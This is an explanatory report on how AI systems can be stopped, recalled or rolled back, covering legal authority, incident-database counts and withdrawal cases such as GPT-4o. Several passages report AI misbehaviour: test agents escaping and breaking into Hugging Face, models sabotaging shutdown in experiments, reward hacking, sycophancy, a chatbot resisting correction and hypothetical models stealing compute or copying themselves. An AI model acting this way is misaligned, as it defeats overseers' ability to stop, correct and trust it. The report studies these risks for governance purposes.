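# Can society stop or roll back dangerous AI systems? Powers, agreements and obstacles

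## What does it mean to stop or roll back an AI system?

Stopping an AI system means ending or interrupting its operation, its availability to users or its development. This can range from a company switching off one feature of a chatbot for an afternoon to a group of governments forbidding all training above a certain size for years. Rolling back is narrower and means that the company replaces the version people are using with an earlier one. Who can stop or roll back a dangerous model, and how, depends largely on how far the model has spread beyond its developer's machines.

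Stopping or rolling back an AI system also depends on people who rarely work in the same organisation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build an AI system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and argues that no structure today connects them. Companies build the systems and make the decisions about them. Outside evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings, but they cannot stop anything. Governments can regulate, but only within their own borders.

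### The life of a model

To make a model, a developer trains it on a large body of data, using thousands of specialised chips, often for months, to adjust a very large set of numbers, called the weights, until the model gives useful output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so how hard it is to stop depends largely on who has a copy. Few companies have enough compute (chips and the work they do) to train a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time.

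Developers and outside experts test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and can start before training ends. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators should eventually use such tests to decide whether a high-risk model may be released at all. If the results were poor, regulators could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training.

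A model can do harm before anyone releases it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, describes an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability in July 2026. The test used about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. The agents got out to the open internet, and some 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

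Developers often use a model internally between testing and release. They increasingly use their most capable models for AI research, with little outside oversight, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* A public release draws scrutiny, and companies often respond by fixing what users complain about. Internal use doesn't produce this feedback, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), and most legal duties begin only when a system is released to the public. The decision to stop a system during internal use therefore rests almost entirely with the company.

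*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several forms of release, including gradual release, gated access and hosted access. The most important distinction for stopping a model is whether it is hosted or open-weight. A hosted model runs on machines belonging to its developer or a cloud provider, and users reach it over the internet, so the developer or provider can refuse any request. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. It can later take down the download page, but it cannot delete or disable copies that people have already downloaded.

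*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a plan for restricting models after release, but only for models whose developer keeps control of access. It calls the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models. The paper is three years old, but this point still holds because it depends on who has copies of the model. The paper also notes that the distinction between the two kinds can be unclear, since a company may give a partner the weights of a model that the public can reach only as a hosted service. It advises developers to take care over such arrangements.

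### The stops, from mildest to most severe

For a model already in use, O'Brien and colleagues listed restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can query the model, limits on its features, bans on certain uses, and full shutdown. The range of options is wider when it includes measures that apply to development and to copies of a model that have already spread.

| Stop | What happens | Who holds the lever |
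|---|---|---|
| Restrict a feature | The model stays available but loses, for example, web access or answers on a dangerous subject | Developer; a customer can cut the tools in its own product |
| Limit access | Some users lose the model, or all users get fewer requests per hour | Developer or cloud provider; a regulator by order |
| Roll back | An earlier version replaces the current one | Developer |
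| Suspend | Users lose the model or service for a time | Developer or cloud provider; a regulator or court by order |
| Recall | Everyone who has received the model takes it out of use | Each holder of a copy; a regulator by order; the developer by contract or request |
| Delete the weights | Holders destroy their copies | Each holder of a copy; a regulator or court by order |
| Cancel a training run | The developer abandons a model before finishing it | Developer; the cloud provider or chip owner, by withholding compute |
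| Halt a class of development | Every developer within the rule stops, for example all training above a set amount of compute | Governments, through the developers and chip owners under their authority |

Regulators and courts can use these levers only where a law gives them stopping power, that is, legal authority to order a stop.

A company can apply the milder stops selectively. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a firm that raises the number of requests its customers may make per hour. Users then find that they can run autonomous agents on the model without interruption, and some use these agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The firm restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking. The firm could avoid shutting the model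 down for everyone only because it had a plan and a list of exempt customers ready.

A mild stop can turn into a severe one if the company has not prepared for it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

A rollback helps when an update has introduced the danger and the earlier version was safe. It helps much less when the danger comes from outside the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers keep finding ways to get more out of models already in use, such as connecting them to new tools, and a new technique may work on the earlier version too. Developers also speak of rolling back training. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that in February it had rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model after finding that the model was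 collecting rewards without doing the tasks as intended.

Recall has a looser meaning in law than in ordinary speech. The EU's AI Act defines it to include returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. When the US road-safety regulator "recalled" two million Teslas in 2023, the company sent a software update and every car stayed on the road. In this report, recall means that people actually stop using the model. Withdrawal means ending further supply, which does not remove copies already supplied.

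Deletion is hard to check, even though it looks final. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained face recognition on its customers' pictures without proper consent, to destroy the resulting models. The company gave a sworn statement as proof of compliance. Perez observes that an outsider cannot readily confirm such a deletion, because anyone with access can copy weights quickly and further training can make a copy hard to recognise.

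The broadest measures target frontier AI development as a whole rather than a particular model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "Halt" for a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems. It would last until the field has good reason to be confident that it can proceed without catastrophe, which they think could take decades. They use "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments call a halt when they chose to. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regard human extinction as a likely result of the present course. Their case for building an Off Switch does not depend on that view, because a government that sees no reason for a halt today might still want to be able to join one later.

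The ladder ranks stops by what they do to the model or to development. Ranking them by harm to the public would give a different order. Cancelling an unfinished training run takes nothing away from existing users, while suspending a model that hospitals and banks rely on for their daily work may hurt many people within an hour.

Agents complicate matters further, because no single lever stops all of one. Perez identifies six places where somebody can interrupt an agent:

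- the model, which its provider can stop from producing more output;
- the connections to outside tools, which the customer running the agent can cut;
- the server that runs the agent's program, under that customer or a cloud company;
- the servers that run the model, under the model's provider;
- the chips, where the lever belongs to a chip maker or regulator;
- the electricity supply, under a utility or data centre.

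Interrupting an AI agent at any of the six points leaves something running or causes something to be lost. If the provider stops the model, instructions it has already issued may still be carried out. If the customer shuts down the server, someone can start the program again elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the records that investigators need. None of these interruptions recalls an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

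### What a working stop needs

Perez's main claim is that people who talk about a "kill switch" mistake an institution for a device. He breaks a working stop into four parts. "Technical affordances" are the technical means, which determine what somebody can interrupt, at which point, how fast and with what side effects. "Interruption authority" is the right to use those means, even when others object. "Epistemic triggers" are the evidence that justifies a stop, and "epistemic standing" determines whether any bystander's knowledge counts in judging that evidence or only that of certified experts.

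His simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. It has all four parts: the button works at once and is generally safe to press, anyone may press it, the danger is plain to see, and no expertise is needed. Yet shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A couple pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

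The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July 2026, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to establish that the campaign made the difference, but they show that a stop mechanism can meet every formal requirement and still depend on someone thinking to use it.

The opposite error is to keep a stop control obscure for fear of misuse. An abrupt halt can throw escalator riders off their feet, and Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled to death by clothing caught in the machinery.

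With more complex machines, the four parts become difficult in different ways. If operators cut the power to a chemical plant without following a set sequence, they may cause the explosion they wanted to prevent, so trained staff hold the authority to shut the plant down. A halted train endangers the one behind it, so on a modern train, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop. Perez argues that AI agents raise all these difficulties at once. The developer, customer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system. The company that profits from the system usually judges whether the evidence calls for a stop, and knowledge of the danger is scattered among different people.

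Unlike an escalator or a train, an AI agent may also act to prevent its own shutdown. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some frontier models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 percent of runs for certain models. The trials show that this behaviour is possible but not that it is common, because the situations were artificial and models often suspect that they are being tested. In a separate benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, models resisted shutdown at a rate of about 16 percent, one of the lowest for any misbehaviour measured.

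A model that resists shutdown can still act only through the ordinary software that runs it, and a person can stop that software by revoking its passwords or closing its accounts. Perez concludes that the controls should be placed where the agent cannot alter them, because instructing a model to accept shutdown is not reliable enough.

Restart conditions are a practical need that should be added to his four parts. They set out what somebody must show before the system may run again, and who decides whether they have shown it. Perez treats them as part of the law that is missing, and found that none of the forty sets of AI rules and standards he surveyed settles who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. Aviation regulators set such conditions routinely. Those in the US let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again only after specifying the repairs that each aircraft needed before its next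 flight. Without restart conditions, a company can resume once attention has moved on, or a suspension can continue after the fault is gone. The prospect of an open-ended stop also gives everyone a reason not to begin one. Practice matters too, and Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop authority as "a claim, not a fact" until somebody has used or tested it.

### Three different tasks

Stopping dangerous AI can mean any of three tasks, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the others.

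**Stopping one hosted model** is the task most existing tools suit. When the developer closes access, users everywhere lose the model, although agents already running may leave tasks unfinished. Coordination is easiest here because one company controls the machines and can act without anyone else's consent.

**Recalling a model whose copies have spread** requires action from everyone who holds the weights, including people the developer cannot identify. This makes coordination harder, and a single remaining copy can put the model back into circulation. The effort against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, gives some idea of the work involved. Antivirus firms, internet registries and service providers cooperated voluntarily, and one participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

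**Halting a whole class of development** means stopping work by competing companies and countries, including work on models that do not yet exist. Coordination is hardest here because each rival stands to gain by carrying on while the others stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a laboratory that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. States face the same problem, so a halt needs a way for each party to verify that the others have stopped too.

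## How often are harmful AI systems stopped, and by what?

Perez found that nothing stopped the system in about four out of five incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. He used the May 2026 version, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. A nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, compiles the database mainly from news reports. Perez believes he is the first to use it to study how AI systems are stopped.

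### How Perez counted

Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop his coding rules and used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to code the other 1,400. Each model received the database's summary of each incident and up to eight reports, but not the other model's answers. The models labeled whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

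Where the models disagreed, Perez settled some cases himself and applied six fixed rules to others. He resolved all remaining cases against his own thesis, for example by counting a doubtful stop as a stop. He publicly registered this procedure before applying it to the whole set, but after both models had finished coding and he had looked at their disagreements on 200 incidents. The registration is therefore good evidence that he didn't adjust the procedure to suit the final results, but weaker evidence that he chose it without any idea of where the models differed.

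Perez does not count an apology, a later patch, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm was over as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, who was scraped and bruised, and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez records no stop. The rule is hard to apply consistently. He does count Uber's 2018 suspension of its self-driving tests, although it came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. The number of stops he found therefore depends on how strictly he applied the rule.

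### What stopped the 241 systems

Perez found no stop in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80 percent. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
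| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

The counts support Perez's objection to the phrase "kill switch", since a device inside the machine is the rarest kind of stop in the table. In the other 209 cases, people in a company, agency or court decided to act, often by mundane means. California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars, and a Brazilian court ordered the São Paulo metro to halt its face recognition. Agencies also grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software had contributed to two crashes. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights, and 13 on private claims, such as breach of contract.

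The table probably understates technical stops more than legal ones. Court orders are public, but a cut-off that acts before anyone is hurt seldom makes the news, and Perez accepts that such cases are less likely to enter the database. Built-in switches may therefore work better than the table suggests, but it does show that once a system was doing reportable harm, people with the authority to intervene stopped it far more often than a device did.

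### Why nothing stopped the rest

For the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez asked what could have stopped the system. He treats a stop as available if somebody could have used it, whether by pressing a switch or invoking a legal power. In 340 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but lacked something necessary, which was legal or institutional authority in 506 incidents and technology in 126.

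He coded no incident as impossible to stop even in principle. "In principle" is a lenient test because it includes stops that would need laws nobody has passed. He also coded doubtful cases as possible to stop.

His main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a software tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. American courts used its scores for years in bail and sentencing decisions. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica documented a racial skew in the scores. Courts needed no new technology to stop using COMPAS, since a judge can pass sentence without a score. But they had adopted the tool without making any institution responsible for reviewing it and, if necessary, suspending it. Defendants challenged it, and the same year the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use at sentencing with some cautionary limits.

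COMPAS could also be coded as a stop that was available but unused, because the Wisconsin court arguably had the power to forbid the tool and chose not to. The two models disagreed about which of these categories applied in 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez chose "available but unused", so his figure of 632 is more likely to be too low than too high.

In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and took it offline within a day, after it began posting racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft ran the system itself, the harm was public, and every new post embarrassed the company. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that no regulation applied and that Microsoft's only other response was a blog post promising to improve the technology. So no outside body set conditions for launching a successor.

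Microsoft had both the power to stop Tay and a strong reason to do so. With COMPAS, the courts had the power, but the defendants were the ones with a reason to stop it. When power and motive are split this way, a tool can still be withdrawn, but usually after a campaign. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and Moharana, 2024) examined 40 cases in which organisations gave up an algorithm because of actual or potential harm, and found a common path from the discovery of a problem, through publicity and dialogue, to a decision. The study included only cases that ended in abandonment, so it can't be used to estimate how often such campaigns fail.

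### The pattern reverses for agents and physical harm

The finding that authority is usually what's missing does not hold for every kind of system. Perez divided the 632 incidents by type of harm, and separately by how independently the system acted.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
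| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white tractor-trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from a bright sky, and the Tesla's driver died. No regulator or judge can intervene in the second before a crash, so only the car could have stopped itself, and the hazard detection it needed did not yet exist.

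Perez uses "agentic" more broadly than is usual in the AI industry. He includes any system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, such as a self-driving car or a patrolling robot. Of the 30 agentic incidents with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. The reversal is therefore good evidence about machines that move around among people, but weak evidence about agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. Chatbots and similar systems were involved in 18 of the 51 physical-harm incidents with missing technology, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

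Perez did not register this breakdown in advance and calls it exploratory. The difference between 87 and 14 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but it depends on his labels for autonomy. Agreement between the models was lower on those labels than on what stopped the system.

Agentic systems were also interrupted more often (32 percent) than assistive systems (23 percent) or non-agentic ones (18 percent). Perez can't say whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. Licensing may be part of the explanation, since a regulator that licenses driverless cars can suspend the licence, while most chatbots don't need one.

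### How far the figures hold

The percentages describe reported incidents, and reporting is uneven. Richards and colleagues, who analysed 962 incidents from the same database, warn that it over-represents surprising or controversial events, draws almost entirely on English-language media and relies heavily on a few prolific submitters. In a roundup for the AI Incident Database (2026), an editor describes searching for incidents in Kosovo that the foreign press had missed, and cautions readers not to treat its categories as measures of frequency. The database is also weighted towards recent years. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October.

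The 80 percent figure could also change noticeably if incidents were grouped differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) asks whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, a question the field hasn't settled. Richards and colleagues found 41 separate entries for Tesla crashes, while Perez's notes have two entries for years of COMPAS scores across many courtrooms.

Press reports are also incomplete, and companies rarely publish an account of what they did after an incident. Richards and colleagues found that 97 percent of the 163 reports the database's editors had tagged as official responses did not meet the database's own definition of one. If a company quietly switched a system off, the models may have recorded no stop because the coverage didn't mention it.

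Then there is the coding itself. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the models gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, and about feasibility in 60 percent. Because most incidents have no stop, two coders would often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

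A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models scored 0.47 on whether AI was central to the harm, 0.46 on what stopped the system and 0.32 on feasibility. A kappa of 0.46 with 80 percent agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 63 percent agreement. In Perez's last pilot round, kappa on what stopped the system had reached 0.77, so the rules evidently worked less well on the full range of incidents.

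Agreement between two language models is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which Claude and Codex had agreed and changed the coding in five. He had picked hard cases, so that error rate may not hold for the whole set.

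The finding that most incidents led to no stop holds up reasonably well under these checks. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6 percent had no stop. Resolving the disputed cases the other way raises the overall no-stop rate from 80 to about 86 percent. The exact figure is uncertain, but stops would be the normal outcome only if there were a great many coding errors in the same direction.

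The claim that authority is usually the missing piece is much more fragile, because of how Perez treats deepfakes. Under his rules, harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms is automatically coded as a legal gap. He reasons that the law lacks a duty to take the content down and a way to enforce that duty across borders. He tested the effect of this convention by recoding the 78 disputed cases that a resolution rule had used it to settle. The share coded as legal gaps fell from 80 percent to 77 percent if those cases became "available but unused", and to 68 percent if they became technical gaps.

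That test is too lenient, because the models had also applied the convention while coding, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal gaps. The legal share falls to 67 percent if those 249 are excluded, and to 41 percent, no longer a majority, if they are all recoded as technical. Recoding every one would be extreme, but Perez acknowledges in the rules that reliably screening such content before it spreads isn't technically feasible. Legal orders also need a recipient, and in 9.4 percent of the incidents that Richards and colleagues examined, neither the developer nor the user of the system was known. Four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes. A takedown removes an image but leaves the model that made it running, so many of these "legal gaps" have little to do with the power to stop a model.

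### Other counts of stopped systems

A different catalogue gives an even lower rate. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced record of AI incidents and controversies, for responses such as suspension, withdrawal or deletion. Of 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned such a response, and in 91 the organisation had abandoned the system. That is about 4 percent, compared with Perez's 20 percent. The figures are compatible because Chappidi and Singh excluded systems that later returned to use, while Perez counts temporary interruptions. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions, and legal or regulatory concerns to about 40 percent.

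Responses other than stopping the system are common. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, and found some action in response in about 71 percent of them. The paper's categories of response range from shutdowns and court orders to staff training, compensation and denial of responsibility. Because it counts articles rather than incidents, its figure can't be compared directly with Perez's, but it is consistent with organisations usually doing something and seldom switching the system off.

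Incident databases also miss most systems that developers drop before release. Chappidi and Singh surveyed practitioners as well, and the 28 usable responses described 12 abandoned projects, many of which ended before anyone used them. The usual reasons were technical problems, lack of resources and internal politics. Respondents cited ethical concerns much less often. They also described five projects that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but had continued. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that technical problems and lack of resources stop many AI systems that never appear in incident databases.

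### What the record can't show about frontier models

Most of Perez's incidents involve deepfakes, defamation, misinformation and biased decisions. Only 120 of the 1,213 involve agentic systems. He found just two in which the system resisted being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot kept bringing up the same political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

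The failure to stop a face-swapping app is weak evidence about whether a developer would shut down a frontier model that had begun breaking into other companies' computers. The app's maker may be anonymous and its victims scattered, and no single incident is likely to alarm a government. A frontier developer is a known company running the model on identifiable machines, and governments are watching it, so a shutdown should be easier to order. But the model may do its damage faster than anyone can respond, and the company has far more to lose by switching it off.

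Perez's data also end in May 2026, before the US government's order to Anthropic in June and the attack on Hugging Face in July. People stopped the system in both episodes, but two cases that became famous aren't enough to estimate how often that happens. A model that a company shut down during testing or internal use would enter the database only if somebody made it public.

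## Can a model be withdrawn once it is in use?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but once outsiders have the weights, nobody can reliably withdraw it. Anthropic withdrew two models on the US government's order in June 2026. It had 90 minutes to take down one of them, Claude Fable 5, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. But refusing requests is only the first step in a withdrawal, and developers have reasons to delay when customers rely on a model.

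### The steps for a hosted model

The developer first closes the model in its own app and in its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. Approved customers could keep their access, as in the example of the destabilised country. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, however, attackers use one company's leaked model to defeat the safety filters on another company's hosted model. The second company considers exempting its approved customers, but cuts off everybody because the attackers could break into the approved accounts.

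Next, the developer ends jobs already under way. Customers' long agent tasks and overnight batches can keep running on its servers after it has stopped accepting new work. It has to record where each job stopped so that customers can repair half-finished work.

A developer needs good records to remove copies of a model from its partners. Some partners may run the model on their own machines, while others only pass requests to the developer. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to record who can access the model and how, which partners have full access, and where every copy runs. If the records omit a partner that holds the weights, that partner's customers keep access to the model.

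Users of a withdrawn model need a replacement. OpenAI can move ChatGPT users to one itself, and when it retired several models in early 2026, existing conversations switched to newer models automatically, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Businesses that call the model from their own software have more work to do. OpenAI advises them to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. There is no time for that in an emergency, so O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to settle on a fallback beforehand, such as a weaker model or human staff.

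Finally, the developer has to secure the weights. A withdrawn model still exists on the developer's disks, where someone could steal it or the developer could quietly put it back into use. The developer can destroy the model, or keep it out of service until an independent reviewer approves its return. Destroying the model rules out later theft but also prevents investigators from examining it to find out what went wrong.

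### Open and stolen weights

These steps depend on control that the developer of an open-weight or stolen model no longer has.

| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke access | The developer refuses requests | Holders run the model without asking anyone | The thief runs the model without asking anyone |
| End running jobs | The developer or its cloud partner ends them | Each holder must end its own | Investigators must first find the machines |
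| Remove copies | The developer instructs known partners | Download sites can remove their pages, but private copies remain | The developer may not know that a copy exists |
| Move users | The developer offers a replacement | Holders can refuse to switch | The thief has no reason to switch |
| Secure the weights | The developer locks up or destroys its copies | Too late after the first download | Too late for the stolen copy |
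| Last effective point to act | Any time before the developer loses control of the weights | Before publication | Before the theft |

Fine-tuning, or training a copy of a model further for a special purpose, makes open weights even harder to recall. When OpenAI shuts down a hosted model, customers' fine-tuned versions stop on the same schedule because they run on OpenAI's machines. With an open-weight model, anyone can fine-tune a copy at home or on rented servers and publish the result under a new name. Taking down the original does not remove these versions or any copies on other download sites.

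A takedown can still reduce use, because law-abiding companies may comply with a recall and cloud providers may refuse to run the model. Their refusal matters when the model is too large to run on an ordinary computer. But the people officials most want to stop are often the most likely to ignore a recall.

Stolen weights may not spread as far as published ones, because a thief has a reason to keep the copy private. But that secrecy also means the developer may never learn of the theft. O'Brien and colleagues also mention attackers who reconstruct a model without stealing the file, and the hypothetical case of a model that copies itself to other machines. In either case, the developer would probably have no control over the copies.

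The time to act on open weights is therefore before they are published, as Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. She would have any required evaluation done before release.

Other models also limit what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a closed model, one whose weights it has not released. The capability stays scarce only until someone else offers it. Suppose open-weight models match a closed model nine months after its release. Withdrawing the closed model on its first day would keep the capability scarce for nine months, but withdrawing it after six months would keep it scarce for only three more. The delay can differ from one capability to another, so a general ranking of models is a poor guide to how long withdrawal would contain a particular danger.

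In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic argued that other public models could already do what worried the government. Maldonado concludes that officials should show that a capability isn't available in open-weight or foreign models before restricting a closed American one. Her test makes sense for dangers that any sufficiently capable model poses, such as help with hacking, but less sense for a fault in one model's behaviour, because withdrawing that model removes the fault whatever its competitors offer.

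### GPT-4o's rollback and retirement

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024. It later rolled back an update to the model quickly, but took longer to retire the model itself. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

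By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. That version had been in use until a few days earlier, and customers had had little time to build on the update.

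OpenAI had missed the problem before release partly because its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor way to detect sycophancy, since a sycophantic model tries too hard to please its users. OpenAI later suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped cause the sycophancy.

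Removing GPT-4o altogether proved much harder. OpenAI dropped it from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some people had grown attached to the model and its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged when it announced the second retirement that subscribers had also said they needed more time to move their work elsewhere.

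OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, though business and education customers could use it in their customised chatbots until 3 April. OpenAI justified the decision partly by saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. If that figure includes free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, it understates the share of subscribers who still wanted the model.

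Even then, developers could reach GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the original version and 14 January 2027 for the last two text versions. The later date is about 17 months after OpenAI first tried to remove the model from ChatGPT. Some customers may be able to keep using a retired model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o to concentrate on the models most people used, not because it judged the model dangerous. Its policy allows shorter notice when safety requires it, so the long retirement is better evidence of commercial pressure than of technical limits. A company facing an urgent danger could act much faster, though it would still have to deal with the same customers afterwards.

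### Dependence on a model

O'Brien and colleagues expected in 2023 that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as more products came to depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which was built for scientific work but produced false statements, after three days. Neither model had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it.

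By 2026, customers had much more to lose. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers objected to a long list of planned shutdowns. One complained of losing models that had taken a great deal of work to fine-tune. Another threatened to move to Mistral, a French developer, or to Chinese or open-source models. We can't tell from a few angry posts how many customers would switch. But if withdrawing a hosted model drives its users to open-weight ones, the next withdrawal will be harder or impossible.

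Maldonado cites British lawmakers who said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn. The model had been public for only three days, so few of them can have relied on it heavily, and she gives no example of harm to a patient or service. A model that hospitals had used for a year would be much harder to remove safely.

Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers, which she considers a drawback of the government's action. But this precaution would make later withdrawals easier, because a hospital with a second supplier can manage without the first. Having a second supplier doesn't help if both suppliers' models have the same weakness. In the leaked-model scenario, companies and regulators hold emergency meetings about whether to withdraw or roll back other models too.

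Contracts can also add to the pressure to keep a dangerous model running. A developer that guarantees a level of availability may owe customers refunds if it suspends the service. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts include exceptions for emergencies, so that the prospect of refunds doesn't lead the developer to restart a model too soon.

### Planning for an emergency

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues set out an early plan for restricting frontier models already in use. It adapts the way organisations respond to computer break-ins and has four stages. First, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers and decides who may order a restriction. It then monitors the model in use. If something sets off a trigger, staff restrict the model, tell the authorities and move customers to their fallbacks. Afterwards, they look for the cause and decide whether the model can safely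 return.

Deciding what should trigger restrictions or a shutdown is difficult. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour, so waiting for senior managers to meet could be disastrous. Automatic shutdowns are faster, but false alarms cut off customers needlessly, and staff who get too many warnings learn to ignore them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore propose a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering certain answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

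They also imagine a night when the people with the most authority are asleep. Between one and two in the morning, about 15 percent of a model's answers stop matching users' questions. An automatic limit suspends the service for everyone except essential customers, who keep getting wrong answers. By five o'clock, the security team concludes that someone has broken in. The team leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive, because the company's written plan allows it.

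The team later discovers that the model caused the fault by secretly taking computing power from other users' sessions. The company then refuses to switch back to an earlier version until it knows whether that version could do the same. The scenario is invented, but it shows a real weakness in exemptions and rollbacks.

### Systems outside the developer's control

When a system runs on machines its developer doesn't control, the best response depends on whether anyone can find those machines. Authorities who know the location can isolate the network or cut the power to a data centre. A victim can also defend its own systems, as Hugging Face did in July 2026, but the attacker may still be running elsewhere.

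RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise to test how officials might respond to a global cyberattack. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers. About a week into the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who or what was responsible was key to shaping the international response.

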